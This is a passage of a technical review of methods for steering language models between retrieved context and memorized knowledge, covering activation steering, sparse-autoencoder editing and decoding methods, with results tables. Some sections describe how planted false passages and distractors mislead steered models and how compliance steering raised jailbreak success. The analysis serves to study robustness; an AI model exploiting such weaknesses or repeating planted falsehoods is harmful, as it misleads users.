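Training adjusts u to make the source answer as probable as possible after the swap, while the model's weights stay frozen. Suppose the target prompt asks for the memorized answer, "Paris", and the source prompt asks for the answer in the context, "London". With a good u, the swap makes the model answer "London", even though the rest of the vector still comes from the target prompt.

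Once the operator has u, the source run is no longer necessary. The operator can leave the intent out of the prompt and set the coordinate directly:

h̃ = (I − P)h + u · c(w)

where w is the intent and c(w) is a fixed number for each intent. For Llama, validation data led the researchers to use 6 for context and −6 for memory.

This differs slightly from adding a steering direction at a fixed strength. The same formula can be written as

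h̃ = h + (c(w) − uᵀh)u

so the size of the change depends on the prompt. If the coordinate uᵀh starts at −4, moving it to 6 adds 10u. If it starts at 5, the change is only 1u. Adding 10u every time would take the second prompt to 15, perhaps far outside the range that later layers normally receive.

### What transfers and what does not

In the fine-tuned instruct model, steering reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt stated the intent. An operator who can write the instruction would therefore get better results that way with this model. Still, steering can replace most of the instruction's effect by changing one number in one layer.

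The same direction u also worked in related models that had not learned the task. In the ordinary instruct model, with no fine-tuning on the task and no examples, steering reached 73%, well above what the written instruction achieved. This result is better evidence that the direction is useful, because steering beat a prompt on a model that people use. Minder and colleagues infer that the mechanism already existed and that fine-tuning taught the model to set it.

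The base model, which has had no training in following instructions, had a pair accuracy of 0% under steering when the prompt contained no examples. With ten examples, the steered base model did better than both the unsteered base model and the steered fine-tuned instruct model. The 0% therefore probably means that the model failed to do the task at all, rather than that it lacks the direction. Steering had little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model. The researchers suggest that this is because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found u.

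Versions of Llama that better obeyed the written instruction to use or ignore the context also separated the two intents more widely along u, with a correlation of 0.908. Weaker versions barely separated them. This supports the idea that models use the direction in normal operation, although a correlation across a handful of versions of one model is limited evidence on its own.

The direction does not carry over to other model families. Minder and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B, from the French company Mistral, and learned a new u for each. The settings differed too:

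| Model | Setting for context | Setting for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −6 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | −5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 150 | −100 |

The reversed sign for Mistral does not matter, because u and −u describe the same line. The larger numbers for Gemma presumably reflect the scale of its activations. Within each family, the new direction again worked in both the untuned instruct model and the base model. An operator can therefore expect to reuse a direction on closely related models, but needs labelled examples of conflict between context and memory, and some training, to find one for a new family.

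The direction learned from BaseFakepedia transferred reasonably well to other kinds of conflict. On the multi-step and arithmetic datasets, steering with it matched or beat the written instruction. However, the models were generally better at giving the context's answer when they could copy it. For example, a context stating that (5 + 1)/2 = 7 contains the answer, while one stating that 5 + 1 = 8 requires the model to use the false value in a further calculation. The researchers found the second kind harder to control with both fine-tuning and steering. This matters for documents because many useful questions ask for something that a passage implies but doesn't state.

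The experiments asked for one-word answers, and Minder and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the direction affects other behaviour, such as following instructions. The method also sets a single number at the final position for the whole prompt, so it cannot treat one passage as reliable and another as unreliable.

### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that three smaller models were harder to move towards memory than towards the context, although the symmetric settings for Llama might suggest that both are equally easy. Two of the three, Gemma2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, have the usual design, in which one stack of layers reads the prompt and writes the answer. The third, T5Gemma-2B, has separate stacks for reading and writing.

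They obtained their direction by averaging, without any fine-tuning. The data covered 27 relations, such as a person's birthplace or the continent a place is on. For each item, a language model wrote two sentences that mentioned the same wrong answer. Elkhorn Ridge, for instance, is in Antarctica. The relevant sentence places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The steering direction is the difference between the average activations:

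v = mean(h, irrelevant sentence) − mean(h, relevant sentence)

The researchers computed v separately for each layer and for three positions: the subject ("Elkhorn Ridge"), the wrong answer in the context ("Americas"), which they call the object token, and the last token of the prompt. They then added αv at the chosen position. A positive α should make later layers treat a relevant claim as irrelevant, so that the model recalls the answer. A negative α should make them treat a passing mention as an answer to copy.

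In the recall test, the context stated a false fact about the subject, and the model succeeded if it gave the true answer. In the copying test, the context mentioned a wrong answer in a vague sentence, such as "Official logs include the Americas entry", and the model succeeded if it copied that answer. The questions came from PopQA and EntityQuestions, two sets of simple factual questions. Farahani and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer from memory and on which they would also follow a false statement.

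They tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction. A strength of 1 had too little effect, and 100 made the models' output incoherent. The best compromise was −3 for copying and +30 for recall. The table gives the best percentage across layers when steering at the object token.

| Model and questions | Recall, question first | Recall, context first | Copying, question first | Copying, context first |
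|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, PopQA | 66 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| Gemma2-2B, EntityQuestions | 53 | 43 | 38 | 3 |
| T5Gemma-2B, PopQA | 74 | 70 | 46 | 21 |
| T5Gemma-2B, EntityQuestions | 74 | 68 | 39 | 31 |
| OLMo-2-1B, PopQA | 25 | 52 | 15 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-1B, EntityQuestions | 36 | 54 | 17 | 10 |

These figures come from the paper's captions, and its main text differs in places. For recall with the question first, the text gives 42% for Gemma on EntityQuestions, where the caption has 53%, and 73% for T5Gemma on PopQA, where the caption has 74%. The disagreement about copying is more serious. The captions describe those figures as the rate of copying that steering induced, but the text describes them as the rate at which the unsteered models recalled the right answer. The text also gives 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma on PopQA. The captions seem more likely to be right about what was measured,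 since the researchers had selected questions that the models could answer from memory.

If that reading is correct, the claim that copying is easier needs qualifying. Steering restored recall more often than it induced copying in every row of the table, and when the context came first, it hardly made Gemma copy at all. The two tests are not equally hard, however. Unlike recalling a known fact, copying a name from a sentence unrelated to the question is a strange thing to do. The researchers call copying easier because inducing it took a smaller steering strength, worked at the subject and the last token as well as the object token, and reduced fluency only a little.

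They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Restoring recall at +30 sharply raised perplexity and worked only at the object token. Steering at the subject or the last token reduced copying but did not produce the right answer. An intervention can therefore stop a model from repeating a false passage without making it answer correctly.

The attention patterns help to explain this. When the context makes a false claim about the subject, later positions attend strongly to the false answer. Adding v at that answer shifts attention towards the subject, and the memorized fact then becomes more probable. By the last token, the model has already taken its answer from the context, so adding v there is too late. Inducing copying only requires more attention to a word already in the prompt, and a small change at any of the three positions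 can provide it.

The tenfold gap in strength is a rough measure. Farahani and colleagues restored recall at early layers (layer 6 in Gemma) and induced copying at later ones (layer 12). Because v differs between layers, a strength of 30 at one layer is not necessarily ten times the push of a strength of 3 at another. The prompt may also have contributed to the gap. It told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if it wasn't, so steering towards recall had to overcome an instruction as well as a false claim. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have shaped the result.

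They also suggest that the ability to switch might emerge with scale, because OLMo, the smallest model, responded less than the others when the question came first. But when the context came first, steering restored recall in OLMo about as often as in Gemma, so prompt order may matter as much as model size.

For an operator who wants to resist false passages, the main difficulty is finding the object token. The experiment's designers knew which word was false because they had put it there. In a real system, the software would have to identify the false answer before steering, and it could then delete the sentence instead. Applying +30 to every name in a retrieved page would presumably damage the true names too and make the model less fluent. The easy and robust intervention makes a model more likely to copy, which would help someone who plants a false passage.

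### Editing features instead of one direction

Minder and colleagues' results show that recall can be easier to restore. Their pair accuracy of 83% means that steering at the final position, where Farahani and colleagues had no success, produced the memorized answer at least 83% of the time. This may be because Minder and colleagues trained u specifically to flip the answer, while v is an average difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences. It may also be because they used models several times larger, or because their prompt during steering did not tell the model to prefer the context.

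A third method also acts at the final position, and it had more difficulty steering the model toward recall than toward the context. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. Editing a few features is meant to have fewer side effects than moving the whole vector.

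Their method, SpARE, sorts conflict questions by whether the model followed the context or its memory, and selects the features whose activity best distinguishes the two groups. To steer towards memory, it reduces the features associated with the context and raises those associated with memory. It subtracts no more of a feature than is present, and adds only enough to bring a feature up to its average level in the memory group. Like Minder and colleagues' formula, it moves activations towards a target instead of adding the same vector every time. When Zhao and colleagues applied a fixed edit that ignored the current activations, the results were close to those with no intervention.

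On NQ-Swap, the methods produced the wanted answer this often (in percent):

| Model and wanted source | No intervention | Context-aware decoding | Examples in the prompt | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, memory | 26.6 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, memory | 22.2 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, memory | 26.3 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, context | 42.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
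| Llama 2 7B, context | 41.7 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, context | 46.0 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

SpARE did best in every row but recovered the memorized answer less than half the time. Zhao and colleagues concluded that contrastive decoding, the family of methods to which context-aware decoding belongs, struggles to restore memory. The results for context-aware decoding support this in the two Llama models, where it added only 7 to 9 points, but less so in Gemma, where it added 15, close to SpARE's 18. DoLa, another contrastive method, which compares the predictions of different layers, made memorized answers rarer in all three models.

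Examples in the prompt came within about 4 points of SpARE for Llama 3 and Gemma, whether the aim was to make the model use the context or its memory, and they need no access to the model's internals. SpARE had a larger advantage on a second dataset, Macnoise, where Llama 3 followed the context 92.2% of the time with SpARE and 51.8% with prompt examples. SpARE needs a trained autoencoder for the model, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only on short answers.

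### When a single direction fails

All these methods assume that the difference between using the context and using memory is similar from one question to the next. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun (2025) studied what happens when that kind of assumption is false. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours other than context reliance, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

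For each question i, Braun recorded the model's activations with the answer that showed the behaviour and with the answer that did not, then subtracted the second from the first to get a difference Δᵢ. The steering direction s is the average of these differences. Adding s made the answers that showed the behaviour more probable on average, but it made them less probable for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

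Two properties of the activations predicted how reliable steering would be. One was how closely the individual differences agreed with the average, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When differences point in various directions, they partly cancel, and the average becomes short. Because the average of Δᵢ · s is |s|², differences of roughly equal length |Δ| give

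average cosine similarity ≈ |s| / |Δ|

In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as s, which implies an average similarity of around 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, which implies less than 0.25. The differences in these datasets did not vary unusually in length, so the main problem was their direction, which a better choice of strength would not have fixed.

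The other predictor was how well the two groups of activations separated along s. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √(½(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups on that line, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. A large d′ means that the groups hardly overlap. With a small d′, adding the same vector to everything moves some activations to where they should be and others somewhere else.

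Braun also tried to improve the steering directions by adding instructions, worked examples or both to the prompts used to find them. The seven kinds of prompt produced quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none was clearly more reliable than the rest. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how the model represents the behaviour, and better training examples may not help much.

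Both measurements are easy to make before anyone relies on a direction for context and memory. An operator could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the intent, collect the differences in activations, and check whether those differences agree and whether the two groups separate. Testing single sentences, long passages and questions that require reasoning separately would be sensible, since a pooled average could hide a group whose differences point in another direction. The correlation of 0.908 in Llama is encouraging, but it relates separation to how well the models followed written instructions, whereas Braun's measurements relate separation to how well steering worked.

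Braun's thresholds may not carry over to Minder and colleagues' method, which trains its direction and sets a coordinate instead of adding an average. But the warning about average scores applies to any of these interventions. If steering towards memory stops the model from following a false passage on most questions but pushes it further towards the passage on a minority, the overall score still rises. An operator would therefore need to count the answers that were right before steering and wrong afterwards.

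## Steering for faithfulness makes models easier to mislead

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods and four models, including on questions where following the passage is wrong, which are needed to find the answers that steering spoils. Steering made the models more likely to follow passages that contradicted their memory, and it hardly affected what they could answer without a passage. But when the passage was about something slightly different from the question, accuracy fell in every case.

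### One question, three passages

Goyal and Daumé took questions from NQ-Swap, along with each question's original passage and its altered copy, which they call the updated context. They also wrote distractors by hand that stay on topic but do not answer the question. One question is who won the 1994 NCAA championship, the American college basketball title.

| Passage | What it claims | Expected answer |
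|---|---|---|
| Original | The Arkansas Razorbacks won in 1994 | Arkansas |
| Updated | The Duke Blue Devils won in 1994 | Duke |
| Distractor | The Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996 | Arkansas |

With the distractor, the model has to notice that the year is wrong and fall back on its memory.

Goyal and Daumé computed each steering direction from 256 training examples. A positive example combined a question and its updated passage with the passage's answer, and a negative example combined the same question and passage with the original answer. They also added control examples, which were questions with no passage and the original answer, so that steering would not damage the model's memory. The five methods use these examples differently:

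- Difference in means is the simple averaging method that Farahani and colleagues used.
- A linear probe is a classifier that separates the two groups, and its weights serve as the direction.
- A supervised steering vector comes from training the direction itself to make the wanted answers more probable.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector.
- Partial orthogonalization starts from a direction for the unwanted behaviour, takes out its overlap with a direction for behaviour worth keeping, and then removes what is left from the activations.

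The first four add their direction to the residual stream at one layer and one position near the end of the prompt. The researchers used 100 further examples to choose the position and strength.

They then made three checks for side effects. They measured general ability with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and perplexity. They tested memory by asking the questions with no passage, and robustness by asking them with a distractor. Each test used 500 questions, and the results are averages over three runs.

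### Better at following, worse at ignoring

The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. Each change is the range across the five methods.

| Model | Updated passage: before | Change | No passage: before | Change | Distractor: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | +0.17 to +0.22 | 0.49 | −0.06 to +0.03 | 0.46 | −0.25 to −0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 | +0.21 to +0.27 | 0.42 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.25 | −0.24 to −0.17 |
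| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | +0.08 to +0.15 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.18 to −0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 | +0.08 to +0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.14 | −0.13 to −0.10 |

Before steering, Llama-3.1-8B was hard to distract. It scored 0.49 with no passage and 0.46 with an irrelevant one. Steering with difference in means barely changed its score with no passage but lowered its score with an irrelevant passage to 0.25. Qwen was easier to distract even before steering, and the same method lowered its score with an irrelevant passage from 0.25 to 0.04. The two smallest models had smaller drops only because they had little accuracy to lose. Gemma fell from 0.14 to about 0.01 with difference in means.

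The usual checks would not have revealed any of this. MMLU and GSM8K scores mostly changed by 5 points or less. However, the supervised steering vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 0.55 to 0.28, and ReFT-r1 nearly quadrupled Qwen's perplexity. An operator who tested general ability and memory would therefore reject those two methods and might choose difference in means, which passes both checks but still makes the model much easier to distract.

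All these figures come from directions computed with control examples, so including those examples did not prevent the fall. Goyal and Daumé ran a parallel experiment on refusals with and without control examples, and the examples made little difference to robustness. Partial orthogonalization, which is meant to protect a related behaviour, did no better than the other methods at limiting the influence of distractors.

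Exact matching, though, counts all non-matching answers as equally wrong. A steered model that replied that the passage covers 1996, not 1994, would lose the point just as if it had answered "Kentucky", even though that reply would be right for an operator who wants answers only from the passage. Goyal and Daumé interpret the fall as models taking in irrelevant information. That seems likely for most of the fall, but they do not break down the wrong answers. They also compared steering only with the unsteered model, so their results do not show whether a well-written prompt could have produced the same gain with less harm.

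### How many distractors cancel the gain

Whether steering helps overall depends on what the search component returns. Suppose that every question comes with one passage, which is a distractor with probability p and otherwise a correct update. For difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B, steering changes average accuracy by

0.17(1 − p) − 0.21p

This turns negative when p exceeds 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.21), or about 45%. On Qwen, where the gain is 0.25 and the loss 0.21, the break-even share is about 54%. The same calculation for all 20 combinations of model and method gives shares between 36% and 56%, so choosing another method would not change the break-even share much.

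The calculation behind the break-even point near one half leaves out the most common case, in which the passage agrees with the model's memory. If steering changes nothing in that case, whether it helps overall depends only on the ratio of distractors to true updates, so it can do harm even when a search engine returns distractors far less than half the time. On Llama, steering does harm once there are more than about 0.8 distractors (0.17 / 0.21) for every true update. If 80 of 100 questions come with a passage that agrees with memory, 10 with a true update and 10 with a distractor, steering Llama gains 1.7 correct answers and loses 2.1. On Qwen the break-even ratio is about 1.2, so steering would come out slightly ahead in the same example.

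The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If a wrong answer taken from a distractor were weighted twice as heavily as a missed update, the break-even share on Llama would fall from 45% to 29%. The calculation further assumes that the measured changes carry over to other questions and to prompts with several passages, which nobody has shown.

The answers in NQ-Swap's updated passages are substitutes. One passage says Duke won in 1994, when Arkansas did, and someone who wanted readers to believe in a Duke victory could plant exactly this passage. Counting the 17 to 22 point increase on Llama as an improvement makes the most generous assumption, that every update is true. Llama would also repeat planted falsehoods of this type more often, by the same amount. If half of the contradicting passages were false, the gains and losses from following them would roughly cancel, and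 the harm from distractors would remain.

### Distractors in ordinary search results

Passages like the one about Kentucky are easy to come by. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a similar example, in which the question asks when Abraham Lincoln was born and the passage gives the birth date of Lincoln's son. To measure how distracting such a passage is, they tell a model to answer from the passage or to output a fixed "no response" if the answer is not there. For question q and irrelevant passage r,

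distracting effect = 1 − P(no response | q, r)

A score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer from a passage that can't support an answer. Scores for the same passages correlated strongly across models, so a passage that distracts one model tends to distract others. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, probably because they look more like real answers.

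*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to check how often this happens. When search compared texts by meaning, using embeddings, more than 60% of questions had at least one passage scoring above 0.8 among the top ten results. Better search components found more relevant passages but also more distracting ones.

That 60% counts questions, not passages, and a relevant passage was often in the same list, so it is not a value for p. A relevant passage limits the damage a distractor does. When Cuconasu and colleagues placed one strong distractor beside a relevant passage and three weak distractors, the accuracy of an unsteered Qwen-2.5-7B fell by 5 to 8 points from around 80%. Goyal and Daumé tested a distractor on its own, which is closer to a failed search. It is unclear how much damage steering would add when a relevant passage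 is also present.

### A direction without a condition

The likely cause is the set of examples used to define the direction. Every passage in the training examples contained the wanted answer, so the examples fit two rules equally well, "use the passage" and "use the passage if it answers the question". The control examples had no passage, so they couldn't separate the two rules. That would have required distractors, passages that don't answer the question, and the training set had none.

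A simplified model shows why a fixed vector has trouble with the stricter rule in any case. Suppose that the later layers take their answer from the passage whenever the projection of the residual stream h onto some direction u exceeds a threshold τ. Adding the steering vector αw changes that projection to

uᵀh + α uᵀw

The added term is the same for every prompt, so an α large enough to move the Duke prompt past τ will also move the Kentucky prompt past it, unless the model had already placed the two far apart. A prompt with no passage moves by the same amount but contains nothing to copy, which would explain why the model can still answer from memory when it is given no context.

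This explanation is an inference, because Goyal and Daumé examined activations only for refusals. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they complied more often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score under jailbreaks, 0.55 before steering, fell by 0.19 to 0.30. In Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produced activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering towards compliance affected both. Distractor prompts may lie close to updated prompts in the same way. A simple check would be to project both groups onto the steering direction, which would also show whether a different steering strength could help.

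Two other findings fit the explanation. Farahani and colleagues found that steering towards "relevant" made models copy answers even from unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues, who built PFaithBench, used training instead of steering. They rewarded three models for answering when the context was sufficient and for abstaining when it was not. When every training context was sufficient, both Llama models ended up answering 100% of the questions with insufficient context. An even mix of sufficient and insufficient contexts worked best for all three models.

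They also found that training on a mix of sufficient and insufficient contexts can fail if the two come from different types of question. When all the sufficient contexts came from questions that combine several facts and all the insufficient ones from single-fact questions, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to learn to recognize the type of question instead of whether the context contained the answer. It then answered 63% of the multi-fact questions whose context was insufficient and refused to answer 62% of the single-fact questions whose context was sufficient. Training on each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context removed most of this problem, and performance on mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same.

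An obvious next step is to add distractors to the steering examples. Amiraz and colleagues found that training with strong distractors raised accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with training on ordinary search results. But training changes the model's weights and can teach it to check whether a passage fits the question, which a single added vector may not be able to do. Goyal and Daumé also warn that tuning a direction on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

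The models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones more clearly. But the distractors were short and irrelevant, and they were not written to exploit the steering. A passage an attacker wrote for that purpose would probably mislead the models more.

### The same trade-off without steering

Methods that don't change the activations can have a similar problem. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from MuSiQue and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension datasets, with passages in which false names replaced the correct ones. The expected answer was always the one in the altered passage. They asked each question with and without the passage. They counted a wrong answer as over-reliance on memory if the model gave it both times, and as a misreading if the passage contained it and the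 model had answered differently without the passage.

The table shows both errors as a percentage of all questions. COIECD is a more selective variant of context-aware decoding. It uses the model's uncertainty about each token to look for signs of conflict, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. ChatQA-2.0 is a version of Llama trained to answer from documents.

| Method | Memory errors, MuSiQue | Misreadings, MuSiQue | Memory errors, SQuAD | Misreadings, SQuAD |
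|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 8.8 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| COIECD | 5.7 | 17.7 | 7.2 | 20.2 |
| ChatQA-2.0 | 21.9 | 1.6 | 23.3 | 2.0 |
| FaithfulRAG | 7.4 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

On average, COIECD reduced memory errors by about 8.6 percentage points but increased misreadings by 12.8. (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe 12.8 as the largest increase, but their figures give 12.5 on one dataset and 13.1 on the other.) ChatQA-2.0, by contrast, made few misreadings and many memory errors. It is unclear whether COIECD did more harm than good overall, because the paper's results conflict. In this analysis, total error rates were 2 to 5 points higher with COIECD than with no intervention, but in the paper's main results, COIECD improved accuracy by about 2 to 3 points on both datasets.

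The passage always contained the expected answer here, so these misreadings differ somewhat from the failure that Goyal and Daumé found. But in both cases the model becomes more likely to take something from the passage and no better at selecting the right thing. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the methods suppressing the model's memory wholesale, which leaves it with less to check the passage against.

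Their alternative, also called FaithfulRAG, uses only prompts and a text-similarity search:

1. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question, writes a short text about it from memory, and breaks that text into separate facts.
2. Software splits the supplied passage into chunks and picks those most similar to these facts.
3. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether they are reliable and sufficient.
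4. If they are not, it adds material from the full passage and reasons step by step to a final answer.

FaithfulRAG makes the model's memory explicit, fact by fact, so that the model can compare it with the passage. On average this reduced memory errors by 6.8 points and misreadings by 1.6, though misreadings rose slightly on MuSiQue. When the passages were unaltered, FaithfulRAG gained about 1 point of accuracy, while context-aware decoding lost 2 to 4. That loss matters for the break-even calculation above, which assumed that pushing a model towards the context doesn't reduce accuracy when passage and memory agree.

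FaithfulRAG did less well in a later retest, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), by some of the same researchers, who were comparing it with their newer method. They scored replies by exact match, which is stricter than the original test of whether the reply contained the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, FaithfulRAG still beat simply supplying the passage on four of five tests, including one by 39 points. Its advantage on SQuAD was 4 points, compared with 17 in the original paper. On FaithEval, whose passages argue for false conclusions, it scored 49.1%, against 53.1% for simply supplying the passage.

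FaithfulRAG does not resist false passages either. In one worked example, the question is what happens when a meteorite makes a planet spin faster. The passage describes fictional research in which faster rotation strengthened the planet's gravity. The model recalled correct facts about angular momentum, compared them with the passage, found no conflict, and answered that gravity would become stronger. FaithEval counts this as correct, although the real effect is a shorter day. The error analysis measures only whether the model reads a passage accurately, not whether it doubts what the passage says.

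Pushing a model towards its memory has the opposite drawback. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) reports that all the methods it examined for making models more truthful also made them less faithful to altered facts in the prompt, by more than 20% on average. This is why some researchers now adjust the balance between memory and prompt for each question, although *When Context Misleads* (2026) finds that even then, stronger correction against misleading passages makes a model more likely to depart from good ones.

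## Deciding for each question which source to trust

Since no fixed amount of steering suits both true updates and distractors, some methods choose the direction and strength separately for each question. The main ones change the model's output probabilities rather than its attention heads or residual stream. An operator therefore needs access to those probabilities but not to the activations. Closed commercial models rarely provide the probabilities in full.

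These methods are still relevant to internal control, because an intervention that varies from case to case also requires a way to determine whether the sources conflict and which one to favour. If the rule that sets the steering strength favours the wrong source, a more precise intervention will make the model give the wrong answer more reliably.

### A conflict as a rise in uncertainty

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduces CK-PLUG, which looks for conflicts one token at a time. The model predicts each token twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. CK-PLUG then compares the entropy of the two predictions, a measure of uncertainty:

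H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

confidence gain = H(p_without) − H(p_with)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 97% and "London" 3% without a passage, an entropy of about 0.19. If a passage naming London as the capital leaves the model evenly split between the two, the entropy rises to 1 and the confidence gain is −0.81. CK-PLUG treats a negative gain as a sign of conflict and adjusts only the tokens that have one.

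For a flagged token, it gives each candidate the score

α log p_without + (1 − α) log(p_with / p_without)

The first term is the model's memory and the second is what the passage added. Collecting terms gives

(1 − α) log p_with + (2α − 1) log p_without

At α = 1 the model picks the token it would have picked without the passage. At α = 0 the score favours tokens that the passage made more likely. At α = 0.5 the candidate tokens keep their usual order, which helps explain why the results at that setting stayed close to those of the unmodified models.

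The main test used search questions whose passages had a false name in place of the correct one. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory, counting only answers that matched either memory or the passage.

| Model | No intervention | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 12.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 9.9 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9 | 17.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 | 9.0 | 63.2 |

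That is a wide range for a single setting that requires no training. But even at α = 1, Llama 3 gave the passage's false answer to 22.5% of the questions, down from 43.9%, probably because CK-PLUG had not flagged the tokens that mattered.

Adjusting every token would be worse. When the researchers switched off the conflict detection at α = 0, the share of Llama 3's outputs that contained either answer fell from 82.4% to 53.8%. Even with detection, the text can become garbled. In one of the paper's examples, a passage names Montreal as the capital of the Habsburg Empire. At α = 1 Llama 3 correctly answers Vienna, but at α = 0 it writes about a "Dynastyczal capital Montreal" that later moved to "Pragma".

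The detection threshold also differs between models, and the formula printed for it can't be right. With the values listed, it would flag a token only if the entropy without the passage were negative, which is impossible. The researchers may have meant to scale the threshold by the entropy without the passage. The method would then flag a token only if the passage more than doubled the entropy in Llama 3 or more than quadrupled it in Qwen.

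A more basic problem is that entropy measures how uncertain the model is, and a false passage may leave it confident in the wrong answer. If the passage moves the model from 97% "Paris" to 99% "London", entropy falls, and CK-PLUG leaves the false answer in place. The long, fluent paragraphs that Li and colleagues used seem likely to have this effect, whereas CK-PLUG's main test swapped single names.

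CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, as H(p_with) / (H(p_with) + H(p_without)), which gives more weight to the more confident prediction. With ordinary Wikipedia passages, this beat standard retrieval in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, usually by less than 2 points. But the rule would also favour a forged passage over the model's own knowledge if the prediction made with the passage were more confident.

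### Letting the request set the starting point

CK-PLUG does not account for what the user asked for. Intent-Guided Decoding, the August 2026 method from *When Context Misleads*, has two modes. In strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer from the passage. In truth mode, the prompt warns that the passage may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer.

The method compares three predictions. The user prediction comes from the ordinary prompt, the context prediction from a short relevant snippet that the model is told to follow, and the memory prediction from the question alone, averaged over three wordings. It then works as follows:

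1. The answer-level memory filter compares a draft answer from the snippet with one from memory. It returns the memory answer at once if the drafts differ, the three closed-book answers mostly agree, the memory prediction makes the memory answer at least three times as likely as the other, and the ordinary prompt makes it at least as likely.
2. Otherwise, token-level correction adjusts each token: p_final ∝ p_user × (p_context / p_memory)^λ. A positive λ favours the context and a negative one favours memory. The correction stays off while the context and memory predictions are similar and grows as they diverge.
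3. The sign of λ depends on the mode and on how confident each prediction is. The odds of favouring the context are d/(1 − d) × r_context/r_memory, where r is confidence and d is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode.
4. Reliability scaling shrinks the correction if its source looks weak. For the context, it checks how well the snippet supports the draft answer. For memory, it checks how well the three closed-book answers agree.

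With these settings, the model in truth mode uses the context prediction only if its confidence is more than 2.3 times that of the memory prediction. In strict mode, it uses the memory prediction only if its confidence is more than 9 times that of the context prediction.

The researchers tested five models on three sets of questions with correct passages mixed with distractors, and three sets with false passages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in truth mode. The ordinary runs used the same truth-mode prompt, so the difference in accuracy is what the method adds to that prompt.

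| Model | Correct passages, ordinary | Correct passages, Intent-Guided | False passages, ordinary | False passages, Intent-Guided | Same questions as the false passages, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85 | 82 | 17 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 | 81 | 30 | 74 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 80 | 36 | 59 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 69 | 13 | 43 | 60 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81 | 77 | 33 | 57 | 61 |

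This trade-off is much better than that of fixed steering. On these averages, the method gives a net gain in accuracy when more than about 5% to 15% of passages are false, depending on the model. It also beat rules that choose between two finished answers. One such rule, which relies on the model's confidence in its own answer, raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on false passages to 70% but cut its accuracy on correct ones to 60%.

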